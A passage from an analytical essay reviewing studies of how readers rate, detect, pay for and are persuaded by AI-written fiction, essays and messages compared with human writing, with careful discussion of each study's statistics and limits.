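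Individual readers' preferences are also hard to infer from a lead that small. The same lead would arise if everyone leaned very slightly towards the AI, or if 92 people in every 100 had no preference and picked at random while the other eight always chose the AI's version. Tures says the quiz told him that people usually pick the AI passage, but "usually" overstates a rate of 54 times out of 100. He identified the author correctly in three pairs out of five, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well half the time.

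The participants also weren't a sample of the public. They came to a quiz whose title announced a contest between AI and humans, so they read with some suspicion, and anyone who wanted the humans to win could try to vote for them. This probably made little difference if most of them couldn't tell the AI's writing from the humans'.

The quiz is weak evidence that the AI writes better than McCarthy, but it is better evidence against the strong sceptical view that ordinary readers easily feel the difference between a great writer's prose and a model's. If they did, the famous authors should have won by a wide margin, even over five pairs of short extracts. Tures replies, correctly, that someone who runs a fast hundred yards may not be able to keep up that pace over a marathon, but in doing so concedes that the AI does well over short passages.

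### What a label does to the ratings

The Villanova experiment suggests that an AI label lowers ratings by a few percent. Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans studied the same effect in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, as Eric Dolan reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026). Participants read and evaluated creative writing by ChatGPT. Telling them that AI had written it lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

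They looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. One of the earliest experiments compared first-person with third-person writing, which might matter if readers especially dislike a machine that says "I". Across the series, their attempts did little to reduce the penalty, and Dolan describes the bias as "incredibly difficult to overcome".

A 6.2% penalty would wipe out the AI stories' lead on quality in the Villanova study. On the scale used above, an AI story that readers believe to be human scores 109. Taking off 6.2% leaves about 102, just below the 103 of an honestly labelled human story. So whether honestly labelled AI stories keep a small lead or lose it depends on which of the two label effects one uses. The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how each scale is numbered. A drop from 5 to 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 6%, but if the scale were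 numbered from 0 to 6, the same drop would be from 4 to 3.7, or 7.5%.

Older studies found the penalty too. Readers in the Florida research rated a story lower when they believed AI had written it, even if a person had. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people human-written stories and varied only the stated author. The AI label made a contemporary story less absorbing for 325 readers, but had no such effect on science fiction in a second experiment with 489. Perhaps readers find it more natural for a machine to write about the future than about contemporary life. But these were separate experiments, so another difference between the stories or participants could explain the result.

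People give different marks to identical words depending on who they think wrote them, and *Il Foglio* thinks this label effect exposes the value people place on an author's life and effort as "an aesthetic prejudice". But believing that someone meant something can also change how a person reads. In earlier experiments, people found identical metaphors more meaningful, and interpreted them more richly, when told that they came from a famous poet rather than a computer program. The OpenAI story, for example, has a sentence about absence and latency drinking tea in empty kitchens. A reader who thinks Jeanette Winterson wrote it will probably spend a moment working out why she put it there, and may come up with a good interpretation, while a reader who knows that it came from a model has less reason to try.

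At work, an AI label can also give readers practical reasons for doubt. If the head of operations learns that ChatGPT drafted a memo about a pump, she may reasonably wonder whether the engineer checked the calculations. Readers of a stranger's short story have no similar concern, so experiments on fiction may underestimate how much a label matters in an office. They could also overestimate it, because readers lose nothing by giving a story a lower mark on a questionnaire. Abel found that an AI label lowered 654 readers' assessments of a story but not the time or money they were willing to spend on it.

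The results come from a period when the models and people's attitudes were changing quickly, and Berg and his colleagues leave open whether the penalty will last, shrink or reverse.

### Why the AI stories might please

The most common explanation for the high ratings is that AI stories are easier to read. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who wasn't involved in the Villanova study, told *Il Foglio* that models learn to become "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual". In much of the discussion that Holloway followed, people also assumed that many readers prefer clarity and simplicity to complexity.

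The explanation fits Russell and colleagues' finding that AI stories are tidy and explain themselves. 404 Media's article on their study, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, treats this as a failing, as most critics would. Someone paid a small amount to read one story on a website may feel differently. She has no particular reason to put up with a confusing timeline, and if the story explains what it was about, she can answer the questions at the end with confidence.

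It could also explain why only 39% of one group of readers identified the human story. If people expect AI writing to be muddled, they may mistake a difficult human story for AI writing. Researchers who compared AI and human poems similarly suggested that non-experts preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the complexity of the human poems for AI incoherence.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that readers prefer AI stories mainly because they are easier to read. If ease were the main reason, a plain, well-made human story should do as well as ChatGPT's. The human stories in Lawrence's study were by established popular-fiction writers, who seldom lose readers by being obscure, and the AI stories still beat them. The students in Appel and colleagues' study presumably weren't writing difficult modernist prose either, yet readers found their stories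 more absorbing than the AI's. A good test would give people stories of equal difficulty, or have them rate difficulty along with quality, and see whether the gap disappeared.

If participants rated a story's "quality" mostly on the clear sentences and sensible order that make it easy to read, the Villanova quality ratings confirm only that models write fluently, which nobody disputes. Fluency explains the engagement ratings less well. It should have raised quality ratings more than engagement ratings, but the AI stories led by 8% on engagement and 6% on quality. That difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, and participants who said a story absorbed them might not have finished it unpaid.

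Sears and Weisberg recruited participants through Prolific, the same website that supplied people for the petition experiments, and people who take surveys for money may not read much fiction. If so, the study is still a fair test of how the public reacts, but a poor test of how people who buy fiction react. The evidence about fiction buyers is mixed. Lawrence's fantasy readers liked the AI stories, but Holloway reports that Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of more than 14,000 self-published titles found that books with signs of AI generation sold less than books by human authors. Sales also depend on covers, advertising and whether the author already has fans, so they are a rough measure of how much readers liked the prose.

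Another reason to expect this result is that ChatGPT was trained on raters' choices. A Prolific participant who reads a single story and rates it soon afterwards is in much the same situation as those raters. ChatGPT was in effect trained for this test, so it would be surprising if it did badly. The human authors had probably written for magazine editors or for people who had chosen to read them, and those readers want other things.

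This kind of practice should help least when the same person reads many stories, because the raters' choices never penalise a device for being familiar. Testing Alexander's guess that the public will tire of AI style, as editors have, would require people to read perhaps a story a day for a month, with half reading ChatGPT's stories and half reading human ones. Experiments on stories so far have involved much less reading. Participants in Villanova's main study read one story, Lawrence's voters read four by AI, and the *Times* quiz showed people five AI passages of about a paragraph each.

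## Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

Most of the people in those experiments were *lay readers*, members of the public without training in writing or editing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared lay readers with *expert readers*, who have such training. They released the study in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with many more lay readers.

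### Imitating fifty authors

The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. Several have since signed contracts with major publishers. Each writer picked authors to imitate from a list of fifty that included Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. For each author, they received twenty excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of one real passage, then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. They were paid $75 a passage and had no deadline.

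Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and excerpts. This is prompting, which does not change the model itself.

Readers then saw two unlabeled passages with the same content, one human and one AI, and chose the better written one. In a separate task they also saw the real author's passage and chose the version closer to it in style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific. They had to justify every choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations.

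For 30 living authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works:

1. They bought the e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt.
3. They trained the model to turn each description back into the author's own words.
4. They gave it the description of the passage that the MFA writers had imitated, which they had kept out of the training.

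### How far the verdicts moved

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the number of times it happens for each time it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage 74 times in 100, its odds of being chosen are 74 to 26, or about 2.8, and the human passage's odds are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 means readers split evenly, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human passage.

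After fine-tuning, the experts' odds ratio for style was 8.16, which the researchers describe as an eightfold preference for AI. This means the experts preferred the AI text in about three out of four comparisons, not eight out of nine. The ratio is larger because each vote for one text is also a vote against the other, and it counts both.

Percentages are easier to compare. They show how often readers chose the AI passage over the human one:

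| Model | Quality, experts | Quality, lay readers | Style, experts | Style, lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

With prompted models, experts mostly chose the human passages (odds ratios of 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for style), while lay readers preferred the AI's on quality (1.82) and were about evenly split on style (1.06). On quality, experts chose the human passages over GPT-4o's and Gemini's four times out of five, but they were close enough to evenly split on Claude's that chance could explain the difference. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages on quality (1.87 for experts and 5.42 for lay readers), and lay readers also preferred them on style (16.65).

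*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the same experiment, reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, while the table implies about 73%. The paper's figure is higher because it is based on one verdict per pair, whichever side at least two of three experts chose. If each of three readers independently has a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

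The evidence that experts prefer fine-tuned AI on quality is weaker than it looks. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human versions, so the result depends on 30 AI passages. The experts also agreed strongly about which passages were better, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because of this overlap, their 270 judgments are worth about 115 independent ones, and the true share favoring the AI could be anywhere from about 49% to 67%. The published range of 52% to 64% allows for differences between readers but not for the overlap. The experts clearly stopped preferring the human passages on quality, but it is doubtful that they came to prefer the AI's. Their preference for the AI on style is too large for the overlap to explain.

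The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned model in a few ways. The researchers ran its passages through GPT-4o again to fix typos, awkward constructions and logical slips. Nobody seems to have done this for the human writers, and one of their printed passages still contains "fanatasizing". Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt did, although the MFA writers had presumably read the novelists they chose to imitate. Imitating someone else may also not show a writer's best work. The fine-tuned model matched or beat talented young writers imitating Robinson, but we don't know how it would do against Robinson herself, because the researchers left the originals out of the quality contest in case readers recognised them.

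Fine-tuning a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The MFA writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the model produces only raw text that someone would still have to turn into a novel. Imitations were no better for authors with more books to train on, even though the researchers could use only two by Tony Tulathimutte and had 22 by Haruki Murakami.

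### What fine-tuning removed

In the Han Kang passage, a young mother gives birth alone in winter and loses the baby. Prompted with the summary, Claude used six comparisons with "like" in one paragraph, including pain "like continents being torn apart". The fine-tuned model had the mother fill "the biggest rice bowl with water" and put it on the gas to boil. Its only comparison described a newborn "as thin as a rat". Gemini, imitating Junot Díaz, had a betrayed woman walk alone on a beach where the sand stretched out "like a metaphor for the distance between you". An expert who read a prompted GPT-4o passage objected to a simile about overcooked spaghetti and to an ending that explained what the paragraph had just shown. Critics had made the same two complaints about the OpenAI story.

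To count clichés, the researchers had Claude list them in each passage and kept only the phrases that two of the researchers accepted independently. They also ran every passage through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI, 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones.

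Among the prompted passages, the more AI-like Pangram rated a passage, the less often experts chose it. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link, and clichés together with two other measurable features accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for practically none of it. Deleting the clichés from a chatbot's draft would therefore probably not have satisfied these experts. Most of what bothered them was something else, perhaps the habit of explaining everything.

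Some of the improvement may come from reusing the imitated authors' own prose. The researchers checked that no passage copied the original it was imitating, but phrases that matched any of the author's books made up 10.2% of the words in the Kazuo Ishiguro passage, 9.2% in the Colson Whitehead passage and none in five others. A few of those words were already in the summary, though, and any imitator will reuse an author's favorite phrases.

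### Why expert opinion moved further

Experts went from choosing GPT-4o's passages 19% of the time to 58%, while lay readers went only from 62% to 70%. Lay readers' choices changed less because the chatbot style hadn't bothered them. Pangram's rating of how AI-like a passage was barely affected which one they chose, so removing the signs of AI did little to win them over.

The written explanations show what each group wanted instead. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers praised text that "flows well" or was easier to follow, and called passages moving or beautiful without saying why. One lay reader of a David Foster Wallace imitation asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations, 126 words against 79, and cited particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view and whether the prose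 justified its emotion.

A lay reader can prefer human writing even to a fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model imitating Tulathimutte wrote a dense comic monologue about a man who comes out to his family by email. All three experts preferred it to the human version, and one praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice". A lay reader who compared the same two passages had to reread the AI one and preferred the human one because it was clear.

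This gap between experts and the public is older than ChatGPT. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that paid online workers could not tell human stories from those of GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's models. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, experts preferred the human stories.

In the first analysis, with 131 lay readers, the gap between lay readers and experts seemed to close after fine-tuning. In the larger sample of 516, lay readers clearly still favour the AI more strongly than experts do, though after fine-tuning both groups lean towards it.

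Interviews with 21 of the writers, held after they learned which passages were AI's, suggest that experts don't always use their expertise. One admitted looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said that with short pieces out of context, the first reaction often takes over. Writers who judge this way are in much the same position as the raters whose quick choices may have given chatbots their style.

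### Japanese endings and a student contest

The two other tests let people work with a model, as most writers who use one probably do.

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and gave each opening four endings. The first was the author's own. ChatGPT-4 wrote the second from the opening alone and the third from detailed instructions. For the fourth, the author worked with the model, editing its text and rewriting nearly all the dialogue. Fifty-eight people ranked the endings without knowing which was which. The researchers recruited them for their literary backgrounds, though only 62% reported qualifications in literature or active involvement in it.

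A first place earned 10 points, a second 7, a third 4 and a last place 1. The joint endings averaged a total of 145.0 points over the 25 stories, the authors' own 139.6, the carefully prompted endings 134.6 and the plainly prompted ones 130.7. Ranking one place higher on every story would add 75 points, so the best and worst kinds of ending differed by about a fifth of a place. Only the gap between the joint and plainly prompted endings was clearly more than chance.

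Readers disagreed most about the human endings, which drew both the highest and lowest scores, while scores for the joint endings clustered near the middle. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI makes fiction safer without making it better. Other studies have also found sameness in AI stories, but two features of this study weaken its conclusion. Some of the human endings came from longer works and seemed to skip events, which may explain some of the low scores. The finding that joint endings were the least original comes from discussions with seven of the participants, because the main experiment asked only for one ranking.

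In 2024 the University of California, Santa Barbara held a short-story contest for its students that accepted human, AI and mixed work. Park (2026), the head judge, describes it in *Creative Writing and AI*. She and two other literary scholars, one of them a novelist, read 41 entries blind. Sixteen were purely human, four purely AI and 21 mixed. All four AI stories finished in the middle of the ranking.

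The winner was a mixed entry, "Stargazers", about a robot in the desert. Its author, Ruei-Jie (Rachel) Chang, began by asking what an AI would find interesting about looking at the stars, and built the plot from the answers. She wrote a draft in a mix of Chinese and English, had Claude translate it into English, and revised the result. She also asked Claude to describe the scenery and the robot's changing emotions. In *Stargazers*, Chang also credits ChatGPT and says it is hard to pinpoint where the work originated. The *UCSB AI/Human Creativity Contest* (2024), from UCSB's Mellichamp Initiative, reports that collaborations also won the art and music prizes.

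The short-story result is weak evidence on whether collaboration helps, since 21 of the 41 entries mixed human and AI writing and a randomly chosen winner would have been mixed about half the time. There were also only four AI stories, and most of the entrants had written fiction for less than a year. All three judges were certain that AI had done much of the work on "Being Ashore is a Trap", a story in odd English that a student had written alone over 15 to 30 hours. The smoother "Echoes of Steel and Flesh" was written entirely by AI in under an hour. The judges probably took awkward prose as a sign of AI, although by 2024 it was better evidence of a human writer.

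### Whether taste can be learned from examples

The start-up founder who thought an editor needs only "the taste of selection" assumed that taste would still matter when everything else in writing became easy. The MFA experiment gives that idea some support. Experts agreed with one another moderately about the prompted passages (0.41 on quality) and more about the fine-tuned ones (0.67), while agreement among lay readers was hardly better than chance (0.08 and 0.12). If taste were only personal preference, the experts should have disagreed as much as the lay readers did.

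The writers may instead agree because writing programmes teach much the same books and standards. One of them said that students arrive with "the same canon", and another compared the sameness of AI prose to the sameness that American MFA programmes encourage. Agreement among people with the same schooling doesn't show that they are right about what is good, or that an untrained reader would be better off with their choices.

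A model can learn to satisfy this taste from examples. The copies of GPT-4o were fine-tuned on books, without any expert verdicts, and experts liked the resulting passages at least as much as each other's. But the choice of books already reflected people's taste, because publishers and prize juries had singled out these authors and five doctoral students in English had picked the fifty. Fine-tuning on a random set of self-published novels might have worked less well, but the study didn't test this.

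Writing good prose and picking the better of two drafts are also different abilities, and the evidence on models as judges is weaker. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that models agree well with people when ranking whole story-writing systems, but that agreement on individual stories is moderate to weak. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) compared a model's scores for stories, out of 100, with readers' responses. When two scores differed by more than 20 points, readers mostly preferred the higher-scoring story. When they differed by less than 10, the scores were a poor guide to readers' responses.

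Taste matters most in the second situation. Twenty competent versions of the pump memo will be very similar, and a model that can tell a good story from a poor one is not much help in choosing among them. These results may not last, since fine-tuning a model on an expert's own past choices is an obvious thing to try. An expert in a narrow house style could probably supply a few hundred examples from old files.

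### What 450 words leave out

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages to isolate voice and style, which a writer has to sustain through any longer work. They acknowledge that a passage can't show plot or structure. They also thought the models of the time could not keep a narrative coherent across thousands of words, but expected that to change soon.

The MFA experiment also supplied the content. Its summaries specified the characters, the events and often the emotional point, so neither the writers nor the models had to find something worth writing about. Like the newspaper quiz, it therefore did not test Falkovich's complaint that models have nothing to say. The engineer's firm could cheaply fine-tune a model on all her old memos, and the model might reproduce her dry style very well, but she or someone else would still have to notice that the pump is going to fail.

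Readers of short extracts may not look for these things. Several people in Asano and Bastos's discussion groups said the texts were so short that they judged the wording and transitions more than the theme, unlike in their usual reading.

Trained readers can agree on qualities that only a whole story has. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) had five experts rate how well each of six AI stories sustained tension from beginning to end, and their ratings agreed very closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also had a model predict many times how each story would continue, and the experts tended to find more tension in the stories whose endings it most often failed to predict. Six stories is a small sample, but the method measures something that a good paragraph in the style of Marilynne Robinson can't show.

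*AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) comes closer to testing prose itself over a long stretch of reading, because the original novelist has already supplied the plot and ideas. Avid fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word extracts from published books, about 25 to 30 pages. The AI translations were readable and hard to detect, but readers tended to praise the human ones for immersion and naturalness. The AI translations also varied much more in quality within a single book than the human ones did, which a test on a single paragraph would miss.

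## Whether people keep reading when they are free to stop

Nearly all the readers in these tests had agreed to finish whatever the researchers gave them. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, came closer to the choice a reader makes at home by stopping people halfway through a short story and asking what they would give to read the rest.

### Half a story by Jason Brown

Martin Abel and Reed Johnson, an economist and a lecturer in Russian at Bowdoin College in Maine, recruited 654 Americans through Prolific in December 2024 and paid them $2.50 each. They gave the participants a short biography of the acclaimed author Jason Brown and told them they were about to read an unpublished story representative of his work. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had actually written the story. Abel and Johnson had asked it to summarise Brown's style and then write a story like his,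 in under a thousand words, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI.

Half the participants were then told that ChatGPT was the author, and the other half still believed it was Brown. Everyone read the same text, in which a professor opens an email from a student who has used AI to find ideas for her fiction assignment. The email makes him think about the novel he can't finish, and the text breaks off as he starts to reply.

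Each participant then made two bids for the ending, one in money, up to a fifty-cent bonus, and one in work, up to six minutes of copying out text. The researchers explained that they would draw a price at random. Somebody who had bid 20 cents would get the ending for 12 cents if the price was 12, and would keep the money and go without the ending if it was 30. Because a bid affects whether you buy but not the price, it makes sense to bid exactly what the ending is worth to you.

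| | Told Brown wrote it | Told ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Average bid in money | 18.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Average bid in work | 2.34 minutes | 2.30 minutes |
| Time spent on the first half | 162 seconds | 158 seconds |
| Remembered who said a certain line | 86% | 80% |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| "Deserves to be published in a top literary journal" (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
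| "Interested in the struggles of these characters" (0 to 10) | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The two groups' bids and reading times were almost the same, but the story received clearly lower ratings with the AI label, by 0.28 standard deviations on an index of seven questions. A randomly chosen reader who believed Brown wrote the story would rate it higher than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 58% of the time.

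### Why the marks fell and the bids didn't

One reason may be that the ratings and the bids measure different things. The label most reduced ratings of the narrator's authenticity and the story's suitability for a literary journal, which are partly judgements of the author. It affected people's interest in the characters about half as much. That interest is presumably what makes someone pay for an ending, and it depends less on who wrote the story.

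A low rating also costs the reader no money, unlike a bid. After the bidding, Abel and Johnson asked people whether they would have bid differently if the other author had written the story. About 37% said they would have paid more for a human story, usually because they found human writing more meaningful, and many of them also cared about writers' livelihoods. Among the 37%, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower and read it a little faster than those who thought it was Brown's, but the two groups bid about the same. Abel and Johnson concluded in a short article that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are."

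Their own figures don't quite support this. Across the experiment, readers who marked the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more. If the label lowered marks by 0.28 standard deviations, it should have lowered bids by about 1.3 cents. The measured fall was 0.2 cents, with a margin of error of about 2.5 cents either way, which easily includes 1.3. Detecting a fall that small reliably would have taken nearly 5,000 readers. The experiment shows that the label didn't cut bids by more than about 15%, but not whether readers ignored their low opinion of the story when they bid or acted on it as weakly as readers usually do.

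The method may also have made the two groups' bids more similar. Participants bid by moving a slider that started at the mean value, and people who didn't much care about the ending could leave it near there. They could spend at most fifty cents, out of money they had just received.

The AI group showed some signs of reading differently. They were about six percentage points less likely to remember who said a certain line, although they spent nearly as long on the text. They were also about eight points more likely to predict that the professor would end up using AI himself.

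The experiment compared two labels on one AI story, and Brown's own fiction played no part in it. It therefore can't tell us whether GPT-4 holds readers as well as he does. Some 83% of participants were willing to do at least a minute's copying to reach the ending, which sounds good for the model, but nobody knows what the figure would have been for a real Jason Brown story. In The Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026), Johnson guesses that models now match or surpass lay writers and won't catch up with experts soon. He hopes to test this next. (The student newspaper gives the model as ChatGPT 3.5, but the paper specifies GPT-4.)

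Abel and Johnson also point out that their participants had already read half the story when they made their choice, so the bids don't measure people's willingness to start reading. A label probably matters most then, since a reader like Mills stops at the first sign of AI.

### Absorption and the missing "I"

The other experimental evidence concerns narrative transportation, or how absorbed readers are in a story. Questionnaires about this don't record whether anyone kept reading, but absorbed readers are presumably less likely to stop.

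*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 stories, half by German students and half by ChatGPT. Each of the 100 students had 50 minutes to write a story of up to 400 words, "as entertaining as possible", on a given subject, such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT wrote on the same 100 subjects in September 2023, using GPT-3.5, so its stories are over three years old. Readers rated their absorption at 4.90 out of 7 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's. A randomly chosen reader of a student's story would be more absorbed than a randomly chosen reader of an AI story about 56% of the time, and the difference is only just statistically significant.

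The researchers then counted words to look for the cause. Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The difference was largest for "I", "me" and "my", at 2.8% against 0.2%. Each extra pronoun per hundred words was associated with about 0.07 points more absorption. Multiplying that by the difference of about 2.5 pronouns gives 0.18 points, or roughly 70% of the gap in absorption between the two kinds of story. Appel and colleagues suggest that pronouns help readers take up a character's point of view.

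This is a plausible account, but nobody changed only the pronouns to test it. A story full of "I" usually has a first-person narrator and perhaps more dialogue, and either might explain the gap. So might length. The students' stories averaged 406 words, slightly over their limit, while ChatGPT's averaged 318, and the two sets hardly overlapped in length. The researchers found no reliable sign that length mattered, but because nearly all the longer stories were human, the statistics can't properly separate length from authorship. If pronouns are the cause, the problem is easy to fix, since anyone can ask a model for a first-person narrator. The narrator of the 2025 OpenAI story says "I" throughout.

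A stronger model did better against weaker human writing. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, had ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-4, write its own versions of stories that researchers had used in earlier studies of persuasion. They wrote in Discover Magazine that the work involved over 2,000 readers. The University of Florida announced that the AI stories were worse at drawing people in. But according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, readers found the AI version less absorbing in only one of the three experiments and about equally absorbing in the other two. Chu also remarked that AI "does not write like a master writer", but his study didn't test that, since stories from social science experiments are unlikely to be the work of masters.

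Chu and Liu also measured *counterarguing*, or picking a story apart while reading it. Absorbed readers usually do this less. In two of the experiments, though, readers counterargued less with the AI version even though they found it no more absorbing than the human one, which Chu and Liu attribute to the AI version's coherence. Apparently a story can give readers little to object to without absorbing them. This may help it persuade the people who finish it without making readers more likely to finish.

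The Villanova readers found ChatGPT's stories more engaging than the human ones, but Appel and colleagues note that recent studies conflict on whether newer models have caught up with people.

### Questions and asides

Argumentative essays have no plot to hold the reader, so the writer has to use other means. Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, counted some of these in 145 essays by British students and 145 by ChatGPT (GPT-4) on the same topics. They included questions, personal asides, and words that address the reader directly, such as "we", "consider" and "of course". The students used 17.0 of these devices per thousand words and ChatGPT used 5.4. The students asked 134 questions and made 91 personal asides, while ChatGPT asked 6 questions and made no asides.

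In one of the asides, a student writing about the Channel Tunnel hopes that it will open "in the near future". The tunnel opened in 1994, so the student was still waiting for it. ChatGPT had much less to go on. In the prompt they print, Jiang and Hyland ask for sixteen persuasive essays on transport, each about 500 words long. Falkovich would say that the model had nothing to tell anyone about transport, and the count fits his complaint fairly well.

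It's much harder to infer an effect on readers from the count. In a statement from the University of East Anglia, Hyland called the ChatGPT essays "less engaging, less persuasive", but the study didn't test whether readers were bored or convinced. The paper itself is more careful, acknowledging that more of these devices don't necessarily make a better text and that students may overuse them. Teachers who have marked many essays that begin with a rhetorical question may prefer essays without one.

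Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, cites five studies with consistent results on opinion words, linking phrases and other features. All five use the same 290 essays, so they measure only one sample of AI writing. He and Jiang avoided refining the prompts much because they wanted the model's default style, and he accepts that the findings may change with newer models. A person who wants questions and asides can ask for them, though they may not be worth reading.

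### Readers on a newspaper's website

In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024, before launching an AI search tool. When readers searched the site, some got the usual list of articles, while others got the same list below an AI answer that summarised and linked to up to five of the newspaper's articles.

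About 21% of searches ended the visit whether or not readers saw the AI answers, and readers who saw them spent 13% longer on the site. They opened fewer articles from the ordinary list and more from the links in the answer, and they more often searched again without opening anything. They read 18% less of the articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they read about 6% more in total.

Lee and colleagues also report that these readers consumed 82% more information. That figure counts an AI answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, so it includes answers that readers only glanced at before typing a new query. The researchers note that a reader who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest. Both groups had the journalists' articles, and one group also had a short summary of them, so the study doesn't compare AI prose with human prose. People consult a summary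 to find something out, and they can be glad of it without wanting to read three thousand words in the same style.

The evidence about whether AI prose holds readers is very thin. Abel and Johnson measured whether people chose to read on, but had no human story for comparison. Appel and colleagues had a hundred human stories, but they collected readers' ratings and didn't measure whether anyone would have read on unpaid. The newspaper recorded what thousands of people did, but none of them had to choose between an article by a reporter and one by a model. Chakrabarty found that self-published books with signs of AI generation sold less, which favours the sceptics, but people buy a book before they do most of the reading. A website that published both kinds of article could learn a good deal by hiding the authorship, assigning the versions at random and recording how far people scrolled.

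### What it costs to be heard

As Tappin argued, a message has no effect on people who never see it. Political scientists therefore divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of the first step. They first ran experiments on Prolific in which two Claude models, released in 2024 and 2025, argued for political positions in a written chat. The chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks.

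They then looked for people who would talk to the chatbot without having signed up for a study. They bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first offering no reward and then offering a dollar. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person, so each persuaded voter costs 20 times as much as a conversation.

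| Source of participants | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no reward | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with video advertisements costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheap, but they deliberately used a pessimistic assumption about video. They asked twelve experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would survive among people waiting for a YouTube clip to start. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. That shrinks an effect of 5 points to 0.05 points, so persuading one person takes 2,000 views at five cents each. With the median answer, it takes about 143 views and costs about $7. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive, although their transcripts showed that people on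 Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people who came from Meta. If the two were treated more evenly, video could easily be cheaper.

The response rate is more informative than the prices. The advertisement offering a dollar reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them replied to the chatbot at least twice. If the chatbot persuaded 5% of those, the campaign changed fewer than four people's minds. Another 29 people replied once and then stopped, despite the dollar, whereas the typical participant on Prolific replied four times. A persuader that does well in paid conversations, as AI did against debaters, may never get to make a second argument to people like these.

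Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They suspect even these figures are too high, because the advertisement came from a university and people tend to respond better to universities. Prolific's 110,000 active American users would yield only about 5,500 votes if all of them took part.

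This obstacle applies to outsiders who have to lure people into a conversation, but hardly to the companies that run the chatbots, because their users come with questions of their own. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three other services in March 2025.

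## Persuasion by a single written message

A reader who finishes a message may still not believe it, and a single message gives the writer only one chance to convince her. If the head of operations reads the whole pump memo and thinks "but we serviced that pump in the autumn", the writer isn't there to answer her.

### Seven studies and a difference of 0.02

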